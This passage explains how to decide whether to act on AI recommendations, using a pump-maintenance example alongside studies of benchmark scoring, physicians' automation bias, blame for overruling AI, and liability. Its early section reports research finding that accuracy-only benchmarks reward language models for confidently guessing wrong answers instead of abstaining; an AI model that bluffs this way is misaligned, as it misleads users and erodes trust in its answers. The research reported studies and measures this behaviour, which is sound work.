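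Weighting errors by their seriousness did not identify the best model when the calculation left out the option of passing a case to a person. On reviews of electronics, with one kind of error weighted ten times as heavily as the other, tri-training had the lowest average weighted error when every model had to answer every case (1.436, compared with 1.749 for logistic regression). Once the models could pass cases on, logistic regression had a higher value than tri-training (0.282, compared with −0.245). A plant that will call a specialist when a fault detector is unsure about a pump should include that option when it compares detectors.

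### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses gets the higher score, and developers use such scores to decide which models and training methods to keep. They proposed changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding a few specialised tests of false statements would leave the incentive in place.

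The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, the scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who went by accuracy would discard the safeguard. But with one point deducted for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

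Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Some scoring has changed since the first paper. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a knowledge test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on an early version, with 54% of answers correct, but VentureBeat reported that on 88% of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, the lowest such rate is 4%.

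In the newer test, too, which model comes first depends on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score after deductions. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, and the last column shows the same answers scored with a penalty of 9.

| | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
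|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 17 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. The last column is probably too harsh on it, because it might abstain more if the question stated a penalty of 9. The company's overall Intelligence Index used to give equal weight, 6.25% each, to accuracy and to the rate of wrong answers on this test. The current version gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding wrong answers, according to Artificial Analysis, so wrong guesses lower a model's score in this prominent ranking, but only slightly.

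A model may abstain often because of how its instructions are worded, rather than because it is weighing the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models that were told to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

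Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of whether each answer was correct. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat the instruction to abstain, but only when the estimate had been calibrated on the same kind of question. When the estimate was calibrated on one set of questions and used on another, with a threshold of 75%, the method did worse than the instruction.

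### Disasters missing from the table

Suppose one missed fault in 100 bursts a water main and causes a further £30 million of damage. That raises the average loss from a miss by £300,000, to £660,000. The threshold probability for shutting down falls from 10% to 40/(40 + 660), or 5.7%.

A flagged pump with a 32% chance of a fault is above both thresholds, so the decision to stop it doesn't change. But at the plant where only 1% of pumps are faulty, a flagged pump has an 8% chance of a fault, and the plant should now stop it instead of ignoring the alarm.

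The disaster probably won't show up in the plant's own records. If the plant follows the AI, it misses 5 faults in every 1,000 pumps, so it would take 20,000 pumps to miss 100 faults. Even then, there is a 37% chance that the plant would have had no disasters, and it would still estimate the loss from a miss at £360,000 based on its invoices. Accident reports from the whole industry are a better source.

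If there are no such reports, the engineer can work out how common the disaster would have to be to change the decision. For an unflagged pump, stopping is better than running only if the disaster follows more than 22% of missed faults, which is implausibly high. The decision is closer for a flagged pump. Referring it to a specialist who is right 95% of the time is better than stopping it at once only if the disaster follows fewer than about one in 48 missed faults. The assumed rate is one in 100, about half that, so the engineer has good reason to investigate it further.

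### The option that looks best

Now suppose the plant tries out ten new fault-detection systems and picks the one with the best result. All ten would really save £3.4 million per 1,000 pumps, but each trial's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of £500,000. The highest of ten such estimates is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the chosen system appears to save about £4.2 million.

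The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. The overestimate grows with the number of options, from about 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options to about 2.5 with 100. An AI system that scores hundreds of maintenance plans and recommends the top one will therefore tend to overestimate that plan's value.

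If the plant has to buy one of the ten, the curse only causes disappointment, because they are all equally good. The curse does damage when the plant compares the winner with an option it knows better. If its existing system reliably saves £3.8 million, the plant will replace it with one that appears to save £4.2 million, and will lose £400,000 per 1,000 pumps by switching.

The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar options:

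adjusted estimate = *m* + *w*(estimate − *m*), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

Here *m* is the average true saving among comparable systems, *s* is the standard deviation of the true savings, and *e* is the standard error of the trial. If *m* is £3.4 million, *s* is £250,000 and *e* is £500,000, then *w* is 0.2, and the estimate of £4.2 million shrinks to £3.56 million. The plant should keep its existing system.

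Shrinking can also reverse the order of two options. A saving of £4.4 million in a small trial with a standard error of £750,000 shrinks to £3.5 million, while £3.9 million in a larger trial with a standard error of £250,000 shrinks to £3.65 million. The method depends on accurate figures for *m* and *s*, which have to come from past results or from judgement. If the plant assumes that all systems are much alike, it will mistake an exceptional system's result for luck.

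### Gains and losses that compound

An average over many firms can differ greatly from what a single firm should expect over time. Suppose an AI system recommends a series of investments, and each is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. The average gain is 5% a round. But a firm that stakes all its capital each round and has one gain and one loss, in either order, is left with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of what it had, a fall of about 11% a round.

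After 20 rounds, firms have on average 2.7 times their starting capital, but the median firm has only 11% of it. Only about a quarter of firms have more than they started with. The average is high because a few firms make enormous gains.

The remedy is to stake only a fraction *f* of the capital each time. One gain and one loss then multiply the capital by (1 + 0.6*f*)(1 − 0.5*f*), which is greatest when *f* is one-sixth. At that fraction, the typical firm grows by about 0.4% a round, but it shrinks if it stakes more than a third. Gamblers and investors call this method the Kelly criterion. The best fraction depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of a gain were 45% instead of 50%, even the average result would be a small loss, and the firm should stake nothing.

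Adding up the averages is correct for most of the plant's losses because they don't compound. A needless shutdown loses £40,000 whether the plant has had a good year or a bad one. The exception is a loss that the plant could not survive. If the plant makes 1,000 of these decisions a year and follows the AI, it will miss about 5 faults a year and have about a 5% annual chance of the £30 million disaster. Over 20 years, the chance is 63%. The disaster costs only £1.5 million a year on average, but if one would bankrupt the plant, the owner might sensibly pay £2 million a year for insurance, even though this loses £500,000 a year on average.

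### The same error in many places

Suppose one fault detector misses each fault with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Out of 50 faults it misses about 5, and it misses more than 10 less than 1% of the time. A second detector catches every fault with nine out of ten releases of its software, but misses all 50 with the tenth. Both detectors miss 5 faults and lose the plant £1.8 million on average, but the second occasionally loses it £18 million at once.

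Between these extremes, the standard deviation of the number of missed faults is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]),

where *n* is the number of faults, *p* is the chance of missing each one, and *r* is the correlation between the errors. For 50 faults and a 10% chance of a miss, the standard deviation is 2.1 if the errors are independent and 15 if they are all shared. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 5.2.

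This can raise the average loss as well as the spread. A repair crew that can handle five floods over a year can't handle 50 in a week, so the later floods do more damage. A table that prices each missed fault separately leaves out the extra damage.

Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. If ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants independently, almost no good applicant will be refused by all ten. If the banks all use the same model, with the same 10% error rate, one good applicant in ten will be refused by all of them.

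If the plant installed a new release on a tenth of the pumps first, a bad release would cause about 5 missed faults instead of 50, provided that the plant inspected enough of those pumps to notice the problem. Using a second company's model for some of the pumps may help less than expected, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Rules that guard against bad outcomes

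Decision theorists have proposed several rules that give bad outcomes more weight than an average does. One is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the same as the loss in the pump table, so the option chosen there is the row whose largest loss is smallest. Applying the rule doesn't require probabilities.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. If *L* is the loss and *a* is the share, it equals

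min<sub>*t*</sub> {*t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)]/*a*},

where *t* can be any amount of money. The best *t* is the loss at which the worst share begins.

Both rules can reject a good recommendation. Suppose the AI system recommends leaving an unflagged pump running, and the chance of a fault is 0.6%. The original losses apply, and the specialist is right 95% of the time.

| | Expected loss | Largest possible loss | Average of the worst 5% |
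|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | £2,100 | £360,000 | £41,900 |
| Shut down | £39,800 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Refer | £12,100 | £370,000 | £51,900 |

Minimax regret favours rejecting the recommendation and shutting the pump down, however small the chance of a fault, as long as it is above zero. Applying this rule to all 860 unflagged pumps would cause 855 needless shutdowns and lose £34.2 million to avoid £1.8 million of damage from 5 faults. Conditional value at risk also wrongly favours a shutdown, though by a narrow margin.

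Conditional value at risk works much better when the manager applies it to the plant's total loss for the year. If the misses are independent, leaving all 860 pumps running leads to an average of about 10 missed faults in the worst 5% of years, at a loss of £3.6 million. That is far less than the £34.2 million cost of stopping them all, so a manager following the rule would now accept the recommendation. The result depends on the percentage chosen, however, and the method does not specify one. With the £30 million disaster included, the average loss in the worst 5% of years rises to about £32 million, and running the pumps is still slightly better. In the worst 1% of years it is about £37 million, and the manager would stop every pump.

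Minimax regret is also more sensible when the manager applies it to a range of probabilities instead of to the two states. Suppose the engineer knows only that a pump flagged by a new system has between a 7% and a 68% chance of being faulty. At 7%, stopping the pump has an expected loss £12,000 higher than running it. At 68%, running it has an expected loss £232,000 higher than stopping it. Stopping has the smaller maximum regret, so the manager stops the pump. With two options, the rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, here 37.5%, with the threshold of 10%, so a carelessly chosen upper limit can change the decision.

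Another weakness is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose option A costs nothing if the pump is faulty and £80,000 if it is sound, while B costs £60,000 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Their largest regrets are £80,000 and £60,000, so the rule picks B. Now add option C, which gains £30,000 if the pump is faulty but costs £200,000 if it is sound. B's largest regret rises to £90,000, because B is now £90,000 worse than the best option for a faulty pump. A's stays at £80,000, so the rule switches to A. Adding an option never changes the order of A and B by expected loss.

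A more cautious rule is to act only if the same option is best at every probability in the range. The kidney-placement system worked similarly, acting only when its whole confidence interval lay on one side of the threshold. If a flagged pump has between a 20% and a 45% chance of a fault, referring it to the specialist is best throughout that range, so the engineer doesn't need the exact figure. But if the range is 7% to 68%, one option is best at some probabilities and another at others, so the rule doesn't select either. If the engineer then keeps the pump running by default, following the cautious rule has probably led to the worst choice.

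The last common remedy is a hard limit. Suppose the board decides that the chance of the £30 million disaster must not exceed 1% a year. Following the AI gives about 5%, so the plant has to find four of the five faults that the system misses. Even with a specialist who never errs, that means checking 688 unflagged pumps at a cost of £6.9 million, to avoid expected losses of £2.6 million. The checks would break even only if the disaster cost £136 million. The board may think that is a fair value to put on the disaster if people could die, but it should know that its limit implies that value. Under the limit, a 0.9% risk is also acceptable and a 1.1% risk is not, although the two are almost the same.

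### How much of this expected utility already covers

Defenders of expected utility theory, the account of rational choice on which decision analysis rests, can fairly reply that most of these problems come from applying it badly. If the table leaves out a disaster, the analyst should add it. The optimiser's curse comes from using a raw estimate as the best guess, when the theory already requires the shrunken estimate. The analyst should also include shared errors in the probabilities of what could happen across all the pumps together.

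The theory can also handle compounding, because the value of money need not be proportional to the amount. If value rises with the logarithm of wealth, losing half one's capital is as bad as doubling it is good. Staking everything on the investments that gain 60% or lose 50% then has a negative average value, and the best stake is again one-sixth. The same approach gives large losses more weight. For a plant worth £40 million, a single £30 million loss is as bad as about £55 million of small separate losses (40 × ln(40/10)). Valuing the disaster at £55 million lowers the threshold for stopping a pump from 5.7% to 4.2%.

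This reply seems right about most of the examples, and an analyst should get the table right before adopting any special rule. It is less convincing when nobody can defend one set of probabilities, or when the people affected will not accept any value assigned to the outcome. In those cases, an analyst who uses a range of probabilities or a hard limit is at least open about what they don't know.

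Shutting pumps down as a precaution can also harm people. If the pumps supply nearby houses, each shutdown cuts off the water for eight hours, and each missed fault cuts it off for about twelve. Stopping all 860 unflagged pumps would cause 6,880 hours of lost supply to prevent about 60 hours.

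## Why people accept or reject for the wrong reasons

An engineer can know the losses, estimate the chance of a fault well and use the correct threshold, and still make the wrong choice. Some people treat a recommendation as stronger or weaker evidence than it is. Others judge the evidence well but have private reasons to follow the system, such as the fear of being blamed if they overrule it and are wrong. A course in statistics might help people judge the evidence, but it won't remove the fear of blame. Most of the research on both problems concerns doctors.

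### Accepting bad advice

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians worked through written cases with AI advice. The cases came from neurocritical care, which is intensive care for serious brain conditions. Physicians chose harmfully in 49.4% of the decisions where the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The bad advice must have caused nearly all of the harm, since physicians rarely went wrong without it. But the researchers designed it to mislead, and a system's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

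A doctor can agree with a wrong AI without having been influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of 140 consultations, and the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). The researchers also ran the AI in the background of 120 consultations without showing its suggestions. It was wrong in 47, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%). Some cases evidently mislead both doctors and AI. Seeing the suggestion seems to account for about 17 of the 57 percentage points, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

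Bad advice is less common in everyday practice than in these experiments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 AI responses (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, together about one consultation in 22, and did not act on it in the other 48.

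In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting bad advice once they see its results. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

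| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
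| Correct rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, so six or seven fewer of them recovered than if all had received the drug. The physicians' rating of the drug for these patients was nevertheless almost exactly right, while their rating for the "highly sensitive" group was too high. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, yet physicians rated it moderately effective even for patients it was supposed to help less.

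Following the labels also made them harder to check. To learn what the drug did for a group, physicians had to see how some patients in that group did without it, and in the first experiment the average physician withheld it from only about three "highly sensitive" patients. Having seen too few untreated patients is a weaker excuse in the second experiment, where the average physician withheld the drug from about 19 "less sensitive" patients and saw about 13 of them recover anyway.

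Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their trust in this system had a detectable effect on how closely they followed the labels, although the researchers had expected physicians who thought well of AI to follow them more closely. The researchers also point out that the physicians had no medical history or other information to check the labels against, and probably assumed that somebody had validated the system.

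Doctors who have studied AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them consulted it, and those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

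Other doctors have coped well with bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. They then showed its advice to 228 American critical care physicians making six complex decisions. Physicians who saw the plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, whereas physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad.

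Doctors probably resist bad advice best when they know something about the case that contradicts it. That would explain why the sepsis specialists did well and the physicians treating an invented disease did badly. It doesn't explain the neurocritical care result, unless deliberately misleading advice is much harder to resist.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 8% of cases, doctors corrected a wrong diagnosis after receiving correct AI advice, but in 16% they disregarded correct advice and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had supported.

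The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays with no other information, and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists. On this measure the AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists, even though it never saw the clinical history.

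Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their readings improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The chance of a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

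Agarwal and colleagues describe what went wrong with a formula for how a person updates the odds:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from one's own evidence).

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to their own evidence and to whatever the AI's evidence adds to it. The radiologists gave their own evidence close to full weight but gave the AI's too little. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

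In the pump example, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. An engineer with a *b* of 0.5 would multiply them by only three and estimate the chance of a fault at 14% instead of 32%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the engineer would stop the pump. If *b* were below about 0.34, the engineer would leave the pump running, and the plant's expected loss would be £88,600 higher.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a person's decisions worse than having no AI advice, because the advice still moves them in the right direction. The researchers prove that the harm comes from counting shared evidence twice, the correlation neglect described earlier. They calculate that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction.

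Reviews of many experiments also find that clinicians use AI less well than they could. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely reaches its full potential. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times), apparently describing the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

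Medical Economics cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better alone, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The sepsis and radiology experiments both fit this pattern. The sepsis specialists knew more about complex cases than the AI did, so their corrections helped. Most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI, so they often lost accuracy by departing from it.

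### Blame for overruling the AI

Doctors also have a personal stake in the decision. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) points out that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors but leave them responsible for deciding when to overrule it.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study in NEJM AI in which Grayson Baird and colleagues measured how much an AI's opinion affects the blame placed on a radiologist. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist. One group of 652 considered a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 considered a missed cancer. The researchers varied what they told the jurors about the AI.

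| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that radiologists who missed something the AI had flagged were more likely to be found liable than those who had worked without AI. Bernstein, a researcher, calls this an "AI penalty". Agreeing with an AI that had also found nothing gave radiologists no significant protection unless jurors learned how rarely its "normal" results were wrong. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty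 in the brain bleed case, but removed less than half of it in the cancer case.

These results imply a fairly small change in a radiologist's threshold. Suppose the only harm a radiologist suffers from missing a bleed is losing a lawsuit, and that without AI they would report a bleed whenever its probability was above 10%. In the brain bleed case, the flag raises the chance of losing from 56.3% to 72.9%, a relative increase of 29%. The expected harm from a miss rises by the same proportion, which lowers the threshold to 7.9%. However, every patient in the study had already sued. A flag in the medical record may also make patients more likely to sue, which would lower the threshold further.

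In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, doctors and laypeople judged how far a physician was to blame when a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce the physician's liability in others' eyes. A doctor who expects this has a reason unrelated to the patient to accept the AI's advice.

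### How a personal penalty moves the threshold

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an organisation that cares only about the losses from false alarms and misses. The person deciding cares about those losses too, but suffers an extra one after overruling the system and turning out to be wrong. The recommendation therefore helps by providing information, but it also distorts the decision by making the person more reluctant to disagree.

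In the pump example, let *D* be the extra loss the engineer feels after overruling "shut down" and missing a fault. The threshold for stopping the pump becomes

*C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub> + *D*).

If the system recommends "keep running" and the engineer fears blame for a needless shutdown, the extra loss *E* goes on the false alarm instead, and the threshold becomes

(*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *E*) / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *E* + *C*<sub>M</sub>).

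| Recommendation | Extra loss from overruling it wrongly | Engineer stops the pump when the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 10% |
| Shut down | £400,000 | 5% |
| Keep running | £50,000 | 20% |

Suppose the system flags a pump that the engineer overhauled last week. Allowing for the overhaul, the chance of a fault is 7%. The plant's expected loss is £25,200 if the pump runs and £37,200 if it stops, so leaving it on is better for the plant. The engineer stops it anyway, because 7% is above their 5% threshold for stopping a flagged pump. Another pump rattles, and the engineer puts the chance of a fault at 15%, but the system recommends leaving it on. The engineer leaves it on, because 15% is below their 20% threshold for stopping a pump against the system's recommendation, and the plant's expected loss is £20,000 higher than if the pump had stopped. In both cases,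 fear of blame kept the plant from benefiting from what the engineer knew.

The extra losses look large only because the table measures them against the plant's losses. Few employees feel a loss to their employer as strongly as a loss of their own. If an engineer gives the plant's losses a hundredth of the weight of their own, blame that feels like a personal loss of £4,000 has the same effect as the £400,000 in the table.

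Routine inconvenience can have an even stronger effect, because the engineer suffers it whether or not overruling the system is right. Suppose every decision to overrule "shut down" requires a report, and writing it bothers the engineer as much as a £20,000 loss to the plant. That alone would lower the threshold from 10% to 5%. At £40,000, the engineer would never overrule "shut down", however strong the evidence that the pump was sound. The engineer who feels a hundredth of the plant's losses would reach that point with only £400 worth of trouble.

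McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to face more blame for taking a risk against advice than for being too cautious. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation may have to answer for a new crime, but if the judge jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out. At the plant, people can also discover that a shutdown was needless.

### The case for withholding some advice

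In this model, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. If people are afraid to overrule a particular recommendation, a designer can reduce the damage by having the system make it less often. For example, if engineers never dare to overrule "shut down", the system should require a higher chance of a fault than the plant's own threshold before recommending it. The best recommendation may therefore differ from the action the system would take if it were in charge.

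A designer can also let the system output "don't know". As long as nobody is blamed more when it does, there is always a way to use this option that makes the joint decisions at least as good, on average, as those of the person or the system alone.

Even a bare probability can act as a recommendation, because a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding some scores can then improve decisions, even though it removes information. In their example, the person has one piece of evidence, *H*, and the system has another, *M*, each equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The chance of a bad outcome is (*H* + *M*)/2. The person loses 1 by taking the risk when the outcome is bad, or by playing safe when it would have been good. The system's risk score, based on *M* alone, can range from 25% to 75%.

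Suppose that a person who takes a risk against a score above 50%, and is wrong, feels an extra loss of 2. The model then gives these average losses to the organisation:

| | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The person decides without a score | 0.375 |
| The person sees every score and fears no extra blame | 0.333 |
| The person sees every score and fears blame | 0.354 |
| The person fears blame, and the system hides scores between about 40% and 60% | 0.340 |

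Fear of blame halves the benefit of the scores, because the person always chooses the safe option when the score is above 50%, whatever their own evidence. Hiding the middle scores, which are 41% of the total, recovers about two-thirds of the loss. The middle scores are the least informative, and the person's own evidence is most likely to be decisive in those cases.

This argument is theoretical, and it depends on the designer knowing roughly how much blame people fear. If people fear no blame, hiding the same scores raises the average loss from 0.333 to 0.336. A hospital might also struggle to explain to a patient's lawyer why its system calculated a risk but didn't show it to the doctor.

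### How well the remedies work

There is only weak evidence that people are more accurate when they reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's, although this order is often recommended. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% without the AI. Liu and colleagues found a greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. Judging first is still useful for measuring shared errors, as described earlier.

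Reading a scan twice may also reduce the blame a radiologist faces for a mistake. Penn State describes a study in which mock jurors, nearly 300 of them (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*), considered a scenario where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had, than if the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading might therefore make radiologists less afraid to disagree with the AI, but the study did not test whether it would help them find more bleeds. It also takes time that they could spend on other patients.

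Error rates clearly affect jurors, but there is less reason to think they help the people making the decisions. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists figures on the AI's performance and 50 example cases, but the radiologists still gave its predictions the wrong weight. The kind of figure may matter, because people can't tell from a general accuracy score what to do about a particular flag.

The jurors may not have used the error rates well either. They became more lenient when they heard that half of the AI's flags were wrong, but a 50% chance of a brain bleed is a strong reason to look at a scan again.

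Designers could also replace instructions with signals that only draw attention to a problem, such as "unusual vibration" instead of "shut down". Engineers can't disobey a message that doesn't recommend anything, so in theory they should have less reason to fear blame. But in the closest test, Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions when the advice was less prescriptive, compared with 56.3% with plain recommendations. The experiment took place outside a hospital, where no one would have blamed the physicians for a mistake, so it measured the harm from vaguer advice but not any benefit from reducing the fear of blame. For now, there is more evidence for clear recommendations that staff can overrule freely.

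An employer can reduce the penalty engineers face for overruling the system without waiting for the law. It can drop the extra paperwork for overruling, or require the same short note whether the engineer agrees or disagrees. It can also judge decisions by what the engineer knew at the time.

In November, the American Medical Association called for laws that go further and protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish their products' limitations, and wants hospitals and others that require a particular product to be responsible for the harm its errors cause. At present, the contract can leave the doctor exposed to liability. In an Alabama lawsuit over a heart-screening tool, the developer was not held liable because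 its licence left the final decision to doctors.

There is no evidence yet of how such a law would affect decisions, and much would depend on its wording. If courts took "used as intended" to mean "followed the recommendation", the law would protect doctors from blame when they accepted bad advice, but not when they overruled the AI and were wrong. In the pump example, an engineer with that protection would still stop flagged pumps at 5% instead of 10%. To bring the threshold back to 10%, the law would also have to protect people who overruled the system for good reasons.

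## Checking afterwards whether the choices were sound

Suppose the engineer stops a flagged pump that has a 32% chance of a fault, and a mechanic opens it and finds nothing wrong. Stopping it was still a good decision, because at those odds it had a much lower expected loss than leaving the pump running. But the plant has lost £40,000, and the manager may well conclude that the engineer should have left the pump on. Leaving a flagged pump running is a worse decision that gets the better outcome about two times in three, so a manager who praises and blames people by outcomes will teach them to do it.

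Luck matters much less over a group of decisions. For ten flagged pumps, the chance that running them all would have been cheaper than stopping them is only 2%, because one missed fault cancels the savings on the other nine. When reviewing a single case, the manager should ask whether the choice followed from what the engineer knew and from the losses at stake. The manager should use a whole batch of cases to check whether the probabilities and losses themselves were right.

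### What to write down at the time

After a flood, people tend to remember having had doubts all along, so reviewers can judge a decision by what the engineer knew only if the engineer wrote it down at the time. A short form is enough for this record.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Own judgement, before seeing the recommendation | Keep running; 5% chance of a fault |
| Recommendation | Shut down (software version 3.2) |
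| Probability after seeing it | 32% |
| Losses | Needless shutdown £40,000; missed fault £360,000 |
| Choice | Accept |
| Reason | No specialist free for a week; nothing in the log explains the reading |
| Review date | 14 March, after the mechanic has opened the pump |

If only 10% of the pumps that engineers gave a 32% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty, the probabilities need correcting. The estimated losses need correcting if the bills for missed faults average £600,000. A manager could also group the decisions by the reasons given, for example to see how many pumps failed after someone overruled the system because of a recent overhaul. Setting a review date in advance matters because otherwise people mostly hold reviews after disasters, and so mostly see bad outcomes.

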